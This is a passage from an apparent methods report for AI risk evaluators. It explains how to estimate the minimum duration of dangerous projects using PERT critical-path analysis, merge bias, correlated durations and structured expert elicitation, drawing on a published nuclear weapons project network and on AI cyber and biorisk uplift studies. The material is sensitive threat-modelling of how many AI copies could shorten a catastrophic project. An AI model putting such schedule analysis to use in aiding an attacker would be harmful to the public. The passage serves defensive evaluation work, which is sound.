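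The times run from the start of the project. If the managers had already completed the preparations when the input arrived, only about 68 weeks would remain. An evaluator who reassesses a model at the end of a deployment window therefore needs to find the longest chain of steps in the remaining work.

### Is optimal planning a safe assumption?

Brown and colleagues assume that the managers plan perfectly. They also call their model conservative, meaning that governments acting in several rounds could delay the project at least as long as the model predicts. An evaluator instead needs assurance that no real project could finish sooner than the calculated time.

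Assuming perfect planning errs on the safe side here, because real managers can't do better than the best plan the network allows and usually do worse. Ford (2003) reports that projects with overlapping tasks commonly reach about 90% completion on schedule, then stall and finish after about twice the planned time. A senior manager at one company told the researchers that developing a product took 225% of the projected time on average.

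Finding the best plan can also be hard in principle, but that gives an evaluator little reassurance. In an earlier paper, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues found that some models of this kind are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Yet in 2009 a personal computer could solve each case of the nuclear model in less than 20 minutes, and an attacker with many AI copies could use some of them to plan.

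However, the calculation finds the best plan only among the options in the network. The 260 weeks may be too long if the network omits a faster route, includes a link wrongly classed as hard, or overstates a task's minimum time.

The project in Harney's talk would produce one working weapon and a limited capacity to make more. If some of the critical tasks served only later production, a project to build only one weapon could finish sooner. An evaluator therefore has to build the network for the smallest outcome that would count as a catastrophe.

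The minimum durations may also be too long when AI does the work, because they describe how far more people, money and equipment could shorten each task. A model that thinks faster than people could beat the minimum on any task that is partly thinking, but the published completion times do not separate thinking from waiting. If a tenth of the 260-week chain were thinking and AI did it ten times as fast, the chain would take 237 weeks. If half were thinking, it would take 143. The 260 weeks is therefore a minimum only for workers at the speed the network assumes.

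### How much a few tasks can matter

The study's results on delays show roughly how much depends on single entries. Brown and colleagues looked for the tasks whose delay would hold up the project most, assuming delays of 4 to 60 months per task. They allowed one delay either to a task common to all routes or to one task on each route. The most disruptive single delay lengthened the project from 260 weeks to 316, and two delays lengthened it to about 350.

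These figures also show how much a mistaken duration could distort an estimate. If an evaluator estimated 316 weeks by including a delay that did not exist, the estimate would be 56 weeks too long because of an error in one task, or in its counterparts on the three routes. Most errors of the same size would matter less, because the researchers searched for the tasks where a delay would do the most damage. An evaluator can run the same search to find which durations most need checking.

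The search has to include tasks outside the critical path. In a small example, Brown and colleagues delay a task with two weeks of slack by six weeks, and the project finishes four weeks late. Each task on the critical path has an assumed delay of two weeks, so delaying any one of them makes the project only two weeks late. Likewise, if an evaluator greatly overestimates how long a task with some slack takes, that task can appear critical and lengthen the project's calculated minimum duration.

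Being able to replan saved little time in the nuclear case. Two secret delays to the fastest plan brought the project to 356 weeks. Managers who knew about the delays and could change both their route and their spending still needed 348 weeks. The most sensitive task had a counterpart on every route, so switching routes did not avoid it. Three routes that share a slow stage give an attacker less choice than three fully separate routes would, so an evaluator should look especially hard for ways around the shared stage.

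Each task has a fixed duration in all these calculations. Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann later studied a similar problem with random durations in *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (2015).

### Why the network does not give a serial fraction

The 260 weeks are the length of a critical path. To calculate a serial fraction or a speedup ceiling from them, an evaluator would also need the total work, which the published totals do not provide.

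The 2009 paper lists how much labour is available, and the three grades add up to 26,000 person-months. Dividing that by 60 months (260 weeks) gives 433, but this is not a speedup ceiling, because the 26,000 person-months are the most the managers could use, not the amount the tasks require. Hiring all of that labour at the listed rates would cost $756 million, about twice the $380 million budget, which also has to pay for energy and materials, so the project must use much less labour than the limits allow.

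Brown and colleagues also state that the costs are fictitious. This matters little for the 260 weeks, because money does not limit the project in that case, but more for results that depend on the budget. For example, an extra $100 million after two delays saves about ten weeks, but the saving could be larger or smaller with different costs.

Even an accurate count of labour would not give the time one copy of an AI model would need. The count would include the hours of scientists, machinists and unskilled workers, and a model can't replace all of them without machines to do the physical work. For a project like this one, an evaluator can report a minimum time in weeks and the conditions it depends on, without expressing it as a speedup over one worker.

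## How long each step takes: three-point estimates and their errors

The 260 weeks for the weapons network come from fixed task durations, but nobody knows in advance exactly how long a task will take. PERT allows for this uncertainty by using three durations for each task. Managers have used it since 1958 to predict finishing dates, and its best-known fault is predicting dates that are too early. This is a serious error for a manager, but it gives an evaluator a safety margin because the project is likely to take longer than estimated.

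### PERT's calculation

Someone who knows the work gives an optimistic duration a, a most likely duration m and a pessimistic duration b for each task. Pollock (1962), in *Planning, Scheduling, and Expediting Engineering Projects with the Aid of Electronic Computers*, describes a as a time that the team has almost no hope of beating. The team should not exceed b either, barring "acts of God". The planner then takes five steps:

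1. Calculate each task's mean duration as (a + 4m + b)/6.
2. Calculate its standard deviation, which measures how widely the duration may vary, as (b − a)/6.
3. Find the critical path from the mean durations, and add up the means along it.
4. Square the standard deviations of the tasks on that path, add up the squares and take the square root. This is the standard deviation of the whole path.
5. Treat the path's length as normally distributed (a bell curve) and read off the chance of finishing by any given date.

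The estimates below give five tasks of the seven-task example the same mean durations as before.

| Task | a | m | b | Mean (weeks) | Standard deviation (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| E | 8 | 11 | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| G | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |

The critical path A-B-E-G has a mean duration of 30 weeks and a standard deviation of about 3. PERT therefore gives an 84% chance that the project finishes by week 33 and a 9% chance by week 26. An evaluator assessing a 26-week deployment window would care more about the 9% than the mean.

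The most likely durations on the path add up to 28 weeks. The mean is two weeks longer because B and E can overrun by more than they can finish early. Pollock cites a study by W. W. Haase of NASA with a similar result, in which using three estimates instead of one made the predicted date later by about a week for every four months ahead.

### Errors in the formulas and the estimates

Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, set out the method's assumptions. PERT assumes that the planner knows every task in advance and that task durations are independent, so a delay in one task does not make a delay in another more likely. It also assumes that each duration follows a beta distribution, which has fixed end points. Finally, it assumes that the path with the longest mean duration determines when the project finishes, and that this path contains enough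 tasks for its total duration to be roughly normally distributed.

Pollock notes that PERT's developers chose the beta distribution by intuition, without solid experimental evidence. He also expected two qualified estimators to agree fairly well on the most likely duration but to differ considerably on the optimistic and pessimistic ones.

MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, examined three sources of error for a single task: the beta distribution, the formulas for the mean and standard deviation, and imprecise estimates. According to Sullivan and Hayya, the study found that PERT's assumptions could cause errors of up to 33% in the mean and 17% in the standard deviation, but that errors would be below 5% or 10% in more realistic cases.

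The extreme figures make sense as shares of the range from a to b. If the most likely duration equals the optimistic one, PERT's formula puts the mean a sixth of the way along the range. But if all durations in the range are almost equally likely, the true mean is halfway along, a third of the range later. For B, whose range is 12 weeks, that error would be four weeks. The formula can also overestimate the mean. Likewise, a task that nearly always takes the same time has a standard deviation close to zero, while the formula gives a sixth of the range.

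Poor estimates can cause larger errors than poor formulas. *Understatement of Risk and Uncertainty by Subject Matter Experts (SMEs)* (2011), a set of conference slides, reports that ranges meant to contain half of all outcomes contain only 33% of them, or 43% if the experts get feedback. One correction in the slides is to assume that experts asked for the full range give the 20th and 80th percentiles. On a normal curve, those percentiles are 1.7 standard deviations apart, whereas PERT assumes six. The standard deviation of B would then be about seven weeks instead of two. B would also have a one-in-five chance of taking less than its "optimistic" six weeks, so an evaluator can't treat the optimistic estimate as a minimum duration.

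Records of real projects also show much more variation than PERT allows for. In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) report the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for several sets of field data. The lowest was about 0.37, the median about 1 and the highest above 2, compared with 0.2 for B in the table. PERT's formulas can't produce a coefficient of 1 unless the optimistic and most likely durations are both zero. Trietsch and Baker add that PERT's beta calculation is a good approximation only up to 0.66, which 80% of the cases exceeded.

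### Merge bias

Even with perfect estimates for every task, PERT sets too early a start date for a task that must wait for several chains to finish. Suppose a task must wait for two independent chains, each taking 10 weeks on average with a standard deviation of 2. PERT schedules the task to start in week 10. But each chain has only an even chance of finishing by then, so the chance that both do is one in four, as Pollock pointed out.

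The average start can be worked out from the gap between the two finishing times. The later time equals their midpoint plus half the gap. The midpoint averages 10 weeks. The difference between the two times has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83 weeks, and for a normal distribution centred on zero the average size of the difference is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times that. The gap therefore averages 2.26 weeks, which gives

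average later finish = 10 + 2.26/2 = 11.13 weeks

The extra 1.13 weeks are the merge bias. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave exact formulas for any two normal variables and approximations for more than two. Ross (2003), in *Useful Bounds on the Expected Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, restates Clark's formula for the average of the later one:

μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) + dφ(α), with α = (μ₁ − μ₂)/d

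Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two means, d is the standard deviation of the difference between the variables, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

In the seven-task example, E waits for B and C, which take 10 and 6 weeks on average. The formula gives an average of 10.10 weeks for the later of the two, so C's four weeks of slack reduce the merge bias from 1.13 weeks to 0.10 weeks. Adding more chains increases the bias. The last of three chains like the original pair finishes after 11.7 weeks on average, and the last of ten finishes after 13.1.

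GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* shows the same effect with probabilities. If two paths each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is only 36%, and a third such path lowers it to 22%. GAO also describes a US Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 tasks leading directly into it. Even if each task independently had a 99% chance of being on time, the chance of all 57 being on time would be only 56%.

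Sullivan and Hayya mention an example by Hartley and Wortham in which PERT underestimated the mean by 172%. An underestimate can't exceed 100% of the true time, so the 172% is presumably relative to PERT's estimate, which would make the true mean 2.7 times that estimate. Sullivan and Hayya add that this bias always makes the project look shorter than it is.

### When one chain is enough

The effect reverses if the two chains are alternative routes and the project needs only one of them. With enough copies, a team can run both and use whichever finishes first. The earlier finishing time equals the midpoint minus half the gap:

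average earlier finish = 10 − 2.26/2 = 8.87 weeks

A single copy would take one route and need 10 weeks on average, so running both at once is 1.13 times as fast. A network with fixed durations would show no gain, because each route would take exactly 10 weeks. An evaluator who used such a network would set the minimum time too high and the speedup ceiling too low.

The difference is larger for the chance of an early finish. One route has a 16% chance of finishing within eight weeks. With two independent routes, the chance that at least one does is 29%, and with ten it is 82%. If the project needed both of two chains, the chance would be only 2.5%. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether a network's parallel chains are all necessary or are alternatives before deciding whether the uncertainty makes an earlier or a later finish more likely.

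These figures use a standard deviation of only a fifth of the mean, much less than in the field data. Gutin and colleagues assume far more variation in their model of a nuclear weapons project. Their task durations are memoryless, which means the chance of finishing in the coming week is the same however long the task has taken so far. The standard deviation of such a duration equals its mean, so the coefficient of variation is 1, about the median that Trietsch and Baker report. If two independent chains have memoryless durations, each with a mean of 10 weeks, the earlier one finishes after five weeks on average and the later one after 15.

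If N such chains run as alternatives, the first finishes after 10/N weeks on average. Many copies of a model could then finish a task much sooner by all attempting it, without dividing it. This requires the attempts to be independent, which they may not be, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Adding attempts also doesn't shorten a physical process that takes the same time in every attempt.

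The project's managers try to minimise its average duration. The governments trying to delay them either fix their delays in advance or choose them as they see which tasks have finished, depending on the version of the model. The researchers also consider managers who respond by spending limited resources on speeding up tasks. The model gives no absolute minimum time, because a memoryless task always has some chance of finishing almost at once. An evaluator using this approach would have to report the chance that the project finishes inside the deployment window.

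### Simulation and the criticality index

Few real networks are simple enough for Clark's formula, so planners use Monte Carlo simulation, which Van Slyke recommended for project networks in 1963. A computer draws a random duration for each task from that task's distribution, finds the longest chain, and records the project's length, then repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that finish by a given week estimates the chance of finishing by then. Because the computer finds the longest chain again in every run, the results account for merge bias.

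GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* applies this to a schedule for building a house. The ordinary critical path calculation gave a finishing date of 10 February. The project met that date in about 7% of simulation runs, and the expected finish was 25 February. A contractor who wanted to be 70% certain of finishing on time would have to promise 2 March.

The result depends on the distributions the planner chooses. GAO's example uses triangular distributions, which rise in a straight line from the minimum to the most likely duration and then fall in another to the maximum. The mean of a triangular distribution is (a + m + b)/3, which gives 11 weeks for B instead of PERT's 10. An evaluator should try several distributions and report how much the chance of a fast finish changes. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* used simulation to check simple textbook examples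 and found errors large enough to raise serious questions about whether PERT's estimates are useful.

Simulation also shows how often each task lies on the longest chain. Sullivan and Hayya define a task's criticality index as the share of runs in which this happens. In the seven-task example, leaving aside D and F, C has about an 8% chance of taking longer than B, so the index is about 8% for C, about 92% for B, and 100% for A, E and G. A fixed-duration network would show C as having slack and B as always critical. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* warns against looking only at the planned critical path, because any task may turn out to affect the finish.

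Whether a task is worth more study depends on the range of its estimates as well as its index. Task A is on the longest chain in every run, but its estimates span only four weeks, while those for task E span 12. An evaluator concerned with a 26-week window could look only at the runs that finish within it and see which tasks were unusually short. The low estimates for those tasks most need checking.

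### Durations that vary together

PERT and basic simulations treat durations as independent, so a slow task and a fast task on the same chain tend to cancel out. In real projects, one good or bad team often does many of the tasks, and the same person may have estimated them all. Trietsch and Baker represent this dependence by multiplying all the durations in a project by the same random factor.

Suppose a chain has 100 tasks, each with a mean of one week and a standard deviation of one week. If the durations are independent, the chain takes 100 weeks on average, with a standard deviation of 10. On a normal curve, it has about a 0.1% chance of finishing within 70 weeks. Now suppose every duration is also multiplied by a shared factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The average is still 100 weeks, but the standard deviation rises to about 32 and the chance of finishing within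 70 weeks to about 17%. An evaluator who wrongly assumed independence would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of an early finish.

Dividing tasks more finely can make this mistake worse. Pollock gives the example of a 100-day task with a standard deviation of 10 days. If a planner breaks it into ten parts, each with a standard deviation of two days, the standard deviation of the total comes out at about six days. The uncertainty shrinks this way only if the parts vary independently.

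Trietsch and Baker tested the independence assumption on five projects run by one organisation. For each project, they used PERT to calculate the probability that the tasks would take no more total time than they actually did. If PERT's assumptions were right, these probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They were 0.0009, 0.0071, 0.3883, 0.8320 and 0.9968. Two of the five projects therefore took so little time that the chance of it under PERT was less than 1%. The sample is small, and the totals cover all tasks instead of only those on the critical path, but an evaluator should worry most about underestimating the chance of such short times.

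Positive correlation between parallel chains brings the average earlier and later finishes closer together. If the two 10-week chains have a correlation of 0.5, the average later finish falls from 11.13 to 10.80 weeks by Clark's formula, and the average earlier finish rises from 8.87 to 9.20. If they always take the same time, both averages are 10. Assuming independence therefore exaggerates both the delay from waiting for every chain and the gain from racing several alternatives.

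### Which errors are safe

The table sorts the main errors by their direction.

| Error | Critical path looks | Speedup ceiling looks | Result for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring merge bias | Too short | Too high | Cautious |
| Planning fallacy (people underestimate how long their own work will take) | Too short | Too high | Cautious |
| Padding (people add spare time to their estimates) | Too long | Too low | Unsafe |
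| Institutional delay (waits for approval, funding or staff that the work does not require) | Too long | Too low | Unsafe |
| Missing a faster route | Too long | Too low | Unsafe |
| Ignoring the gain from racing several routes | Too long | Too low | Unsafe |

The speedup ceiling column assumes that the total work figure is right. If people underestimate every task by the same percentage, their estimates of the total work and the critical path are both too low by that percentage. The ceiling is then unchanged, but the minimum time in weeks is still too short.

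The field data contain strong evidence of overruns. Trietsch and Baker calculated the date by which PERT would give each of nine projects with the same manager a 90% chance of finishing. Eight of the nine would have missed their dates, mainly because the estimates were consistently too optimistic, though the independence assumption contributed. As in the five-project test, the comparison added up the times for all tasks, as if they had been done one after another.

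Trietsch and Baker also report that none of their data sets showed a pessimistic bias, which suggests that padding is less common than some planners believe. However, their figures for one residential construction project seem to show one. Many of its tasks were recorded as taking exactly their estimated time, because people who finish early often report that they finished on time. After a correction for this, the fitted distribution implies that the median task took only about 76% of its estimated time. In the nine-project group, nobody recorded any task as early. An evaluator needs to know how quickly a task can be done, and records like these don't show it.

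Padding can also enter through the pessimistic estimate alone. GAO notes that experts may raise this figure to allow for problems they can't name. If the expert for B raised it from 18 weeks to 24, PERT's mean would rise from 10 weeks to 11, even though the work hadn't changed.

If an evaluator takes durations from people's plans and those plans were too optimistic, there is a safety margin, because the real project will probably take longer than the calculated minimum. Actual times from finished projects already include the overruns, along with any waiting that an attacker could avoid, so using them removes the margin and may make the calculated minimum too long.

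The usual correction for optimism is therefore risky here. Trietsch and Baker adjust the estimates for a new project using the ratios of actual to estimated times in the organisation's other projects. With this method, eight of the nine projects would have met their 90% dates. This is a clear improvement for a manager, but an evaluator who lengthened every task by its average past overrun would be assuming that the next team will be just as slow. Keeping the full spread of ratios and looking at the chance of a fast finish would be safer.

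### How few times anyone has measured

Measured times for people doing long tasks would help separate these errors, but few exist, even for software work. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. In January, METR (2026) described an enlarged set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

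METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its measured human times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the people in its tests know less about the context than professionals who do similar work every day. An evaluator who added up such times along a critical path would overestimate the project's minimum duration, which is unsafe because the project could finish sooner than the estimate.

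Eight hours is also short compared with the steps of a large project. Task E in the example takes 12 weeks, or 480 hours at 40 hours a week. For steps that long, an evaluator will usually have to rely on the judgement of people who know the work.

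## Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting experts' judgements. The result depends on what the evaluator asks and how the evaluator combines the answers.

### Tasks instead of a fraction

If the evaluator asked experts what share of the project is serial, the answers would be hard to use. Two experts who both say 0.1 may have different ratios in mind. People who work on projects often see tasks finish early or late, but they never see a serial fraction, so they can't learn from their mistakes in estimating it. Small differences between answers also have large effects, since an answer of 0.02 instead of 0.05 raises the estimated speedup ceiling from 20 to 50.

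It is better to ask experts about the parts of the project. For each task, the expert says which other tasks must finish first, what would go wrong if the team didn't wait, and the shortest time any team would need if it had all the people and equipment it could use. The expert also says how much of that time is spent waiting, because a faster model shortens only the thinking. The evaluator then uses these answers to calculate the critical path.

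The wording of the question about time matters. An expert asked "How long does this take?" will probably give a typical time, which is too long to use as a minimum.

Few people could judge a whole weapons project, but many could judge the part they know if asked about it separately. Separate questions also show which link between tasks, or which task's duration, causes a disagreement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar reason for publishing detailed estimates.

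Finally, the evaluator can check the calculated critical path by asking each expert for the shortest time in which anyone could finish the whole project. If the answer is much shorter, the network may contain an unnecessary link or be missing a faster route.

### Two rounds of estimates

In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts answer alone, discuss their answers, then answer alone again. Answering privately first stops the most senior or talkative person from setting everyone's starting point.

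Murray and colleagues used a version of this protocol to study how AI could help cyberattackers. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They also wrote down their reasons. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) then led an online workshop, after which the experts gave their final estimates.

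Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the evaluator has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose an expert estimates that the shortest possible time for a task is 10 weeks, with a plausible range of 7 to 16, and is 60% confident in that range. A simple way to get a 90% range is to multiply each end's distance from 10 by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 5.5 to 19 weeks. The low end, which matters most to an evaluator, falls from 7 weeks to 5.5.

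Discussion is especially useful for links and routes. One expert may know a method that the others have never seen, and the others can then say whether it would work. The evaluator should keep the first-round estimates of duration, because people sometimes move their estimates towards the group's without having learned anything, and the lowest estimates may disappear.

Questioning experts takes a lot of time. For one attack scenario, each expert in the study by Murray and colleagues had to make 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, puts the effort at up to a month of part-time work per scenario. A panel could not examine every entry this closely in a network as large as the published one for a nuclear weapon. An evaluator could instead build a rough network with one or two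 people, find the entries that most affect the result, and question the full panel about those. The evaluator also needs to ask the panel an open question about faster ways to reach the goal, because the rough network may leave some out.

### Test questions and performance weights

Some experts are much better than others at judging what they don't know. Roger Cooke's classical model measures this with test questions. Experts answer about ten questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will learn later (Cooke and Colson 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*). The organisers then weight each expert's answers to the real questions by how well that expert did on the test.

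Experts typically give three figures for each question: a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If p is the expected share for an interval and q is the share that actually fell in it, the mismatch over all four intervals is

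D = sum of q × ln(q/p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The organisers find it by comparing 2nD, where n is the number of test questions, with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose one expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of ten true values. D is then 0.044 and the calibration score is 0.83. An overconfident expert's counts might be 3, 2, 2 and 3, so that six of the ten true values lie outside ranges meant to contain nine. D is then 0.75 and the score is about 0.002.

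An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Organisers can set the weight to zero if calibration is too poor. Even if the overconfident expert had three times the information score, the well-calibrated expert would get about 150 times the weight.

The evidence suggests that testing experts is worthwhile. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the classical model from 2006 to March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. The performance-weighted combination was more accurate overall and more informative than the equal-weighted one. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when the same test questions were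 used to set the weights and to judge the result.

Using the same test questions to set performance weights and to judge the result favours those weights. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses attempts by several researchers to avoid this by setting the weights with some of the questions and judging the result with the rest. High scores could also be luck. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) tested this by randomly scrambling the answers within panels, and concluded that chance could not explain the differences between experts. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote all of these evaluations, so independent checks would be valuable.

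Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding". An evaluator of dangerous projects would have particular trouble finding suitable test questions, because someone who judges typical durations well may judge minimum durations poorly. Questions about the fastest known completion of similar civilian work would be a closer match.

The weights are also better suited to combining estimates of duration than to choosing which methods to consider. An expert with a low score may be the only one who knows a faster method, so the evaluator should investigate that method whatever the expert's weight.

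### Recent studies of AI-enabled misuse

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 asked experts about steps or times in AI-enabled misuse, but their results do not give a critical path. Murray and colleagues divided cyberattacks into steps and asked experts to estimate the chance of success at each step, the number of attackers and attempts, and the harm. They multiplied the chances to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds, a calculation that uses neither the order of the steps nor their durations. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimated the chance of success at one step of a six-step scenario.

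Google DeepMind came closer to asking about time in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). Experts judged the relative cost of each phase of past attacks, counting time, effort and knowledge together. This combined measure can't replace a duration, because two days of highly skilled work could score the same as two months of easy work but would add much less to a critical path.

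Other researchers have collected times for single tasks. Lyptus Research tested AI models on offensive security tasks with the help of ten professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Think Fast* (2026) reuses some of these times. In one set of 127 short tasks, 36 had real timings, ranging from one second to six minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also estimates how long an expert would need for each task in its narrow cyber suite. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) says his earlier time estimates relied heavily on AI assistance and describes plans to pay a security expert for better ones.

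An evaluator can't just add these times, because they don't show which tasks depend on which. They also describe usual speed. When a task in the Lyptus data has several timings, *Think Fast* uses their geometric mean. If two people took two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours, even though the faster person showed that two is possible.

Experts are likely to disagree widely about durations. In the study by Murray and colleagues, answers varied much more for quantities than for probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 1. Some experts also gave narrow ranges far from everyone else's answers. If experts took disagreement as a sign that they might be wrong, they would give wider ranges when their answers were further from the group average. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts,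 so for at least one expert the two were almost unrelated.

Experts have also misjudged AI's effects in both directions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted three laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI models from mid-2025 would complete all three tasks, but only 5.2% did. For novices with only the internet, the median forecast was 12%, and 6.6% completed all three. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 40% with AI and 30% with only the internet. Superforecasters were the most accurate, although these groups of forecasters were small.

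These forecasters overestimated the danger, but experts can also underestimate it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the experts expected AI to match top virology teams at troubleshooting only after 2030, but later tests showed that it already had. An evaluator therefore can't correct expert opinion by shifting it a fixed amount in one direction.

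### Combining the answers

Suppose two experts put the serial fraction of a project at 0.02 and 0.20, which gives speedup ceilings of 50 and 5. An evaluator who wants a single figure can get very different answers depending on how they combine the two estimates.

| Method | Pooled serial fraction | Speedup ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Average the fractions | 0.11 | 9.1 |
| Take the geometric mean | 0.063 | 15.8 |
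| Average the ceilings | 0.036 | 27.5 |

Two experts might agree that the total work is 1,000 weeks but disagree about the critical path, with one estimating 20 weeks and the other 200. Averaging the fractions of work that must be done in sequence (2% and 20%) gives a critical path of 110 weeks. Averaging the maximum speedups (50x and 5x) gives one of about 36 weeks. The geometric mean gives 63 weeks whether the evaluator starts from the fractions or the speedups.

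An evaluator who used either of the first two methods to assess a one-year deployment window would conclude that the project can't finish in time, while one who used the third would conclude that it might. If the experts are equally credible, it is better to report a 50% chance that the minimum is 20 weeks and a 50% chance that it is 200.

The same problem arises with ranges. Suppose one expert's 90% range for a task is 4 to 8 weeks and another's is 20 to 40. Averaging the end points gives 12 to 24 weeks, most of which falls outside both experts' ranges. Colson and Cooke focus instead on linear pooling, which averages the experts' probabilities. In this example, it gives about a 48% chance that the task takes less than 8 weeks.

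Averaging the experts' durations before calculating the critical path causes another error. In the seven-task example, suppose one expert thinks B takes 16 weeks and C takes 4, while another thinks the reverse. E can't start until both are done, so each expert's critical path is 36 weeks. With the average durations, B and C both take 10 weeks and the critical path is only 30. This error is cautious because it underestimates the minimum time. But if E needed only one of B and C, each expert would expect the project to take 24 weeks, while the average durations would still give 30, so an evaluator would overestimate the minimum time by six weeks.

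Experts may also disagree about the links. If one thinks E needs the result of B and another thinks only G does, their critical paths are 30 and 26 weeks. Averaging their answers would create half a link, which no real project has, so the evaluator should calculate each expert's network separately and then combine the results. Murray and colleagues do something similar in their risk model. For each run of the simulation, they pick one expert at random and use that expert's answers throughout.

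This method keeps each expert's answers consistent, but can miss the shortest possible critical path. Suppose one expert cuts B from 10 weeks to 6 and another cuts E from 12 to 8, and they otherwise agree with the original network. Each gets a critical path of 26 weeks, but if both are right, it is 22. The evaluator should therefore also calculate a network from the shortest plausible durations and the fewest required links that any expert gave. The result may be unrealistically short, but if the project still can't finish inside the window, the inability argument has much stronger support.

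### Five AI researchers and 900 times the labour

The closest existing exercise for AI research is *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. It is based on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each employee of their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the original labour. In this scenario, the computing power available for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on separate computing power.

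Each researcher first chose a real project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how long it would take in this scenario. The interviewers then asked how quickly the company could make several years' worth of normal progress. Forethought summarises the answers as 2 to 20 times the usual pace, with great uncertainty. Most of the researchers said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run, which depends on computing power.

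If only the labour became 900 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's formula with N = 900 would give the overall speedup. Solving it for the unaccelerated share gives

share = (900/speedup − 1)/899

A speedup of 20 gives a share of 0.05, and a speedup of 2 gives 0.50. The table applies the formula to each researcher's estimates of overall progress.

| Researcher | Speedup of one project | Speedup of overall progress | Implied share |
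|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 | 0.10 to 0.33 |

These shares are not serial fractions, because the factor of 900 combines more copies with faster thinking, and only faster thinking shortens a chain of steps. Suppose every step of a project has to wait for the one before, so the true serial fraction is 1, and 90% of the time is spent thinking and 10% waiting for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast cuts the time to 0.1 + 0.9/30, or 0.13 of the original, a speedup of 7.7. From that speedup, the formula gives an unaccelerated share of 0.13 instead of 1.

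Waiting for computing power is also different from having to work in a set order. Two independent experiments may have to run one after the other because the company has too few chips, but more chips would let them run together. One researcher said experiments were already queued.

The copies could also change the work itself. Some researchers expected them to choose better experiments, stop poor ones early or test more ideas at small scale. That would reduce the number of experiments, whereas Amdahl's formula assumes the work stays the same.

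The answers aren't consistent with a fixed share. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress in 0.3 years, which implies a share of 0.10, but ten years of progress in three or four years, which implies 0.30 to 0.40. Researcher 5's estimates imply a share that falls from 0.33 for three years of progress to between 0.10 and 0.20 for ten.

The researchers disagreed more when asked about separate sources of speedup. Researcher 5 thought that better allocation of people and computing power would speed up a whole project by 5%, while researcher 3 thought it could make a project 10 to 100 times faster. Multiplying the low ends of researcher 3's four estimates for separate improvements gives a speedup of 400 times, far above the same person's estimate of 20 times for overall progress. This may be partly because the improvements overlap and most of the estimates cover only the experimental part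 of a project. An evaluator needs a network to combine such answers.

Forethought found its interviewees through existing professional contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fairly rapid AI progress. Researchers and economists still disagree about how much AI research is limited by computing power. Future interviewers could separate this limit from the need to do work in sequence by asking about 900 copies at human speed, then one copy at 900 times human speed, and then either case with unlimited computing power.

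### Scarce experts and sensitive answers

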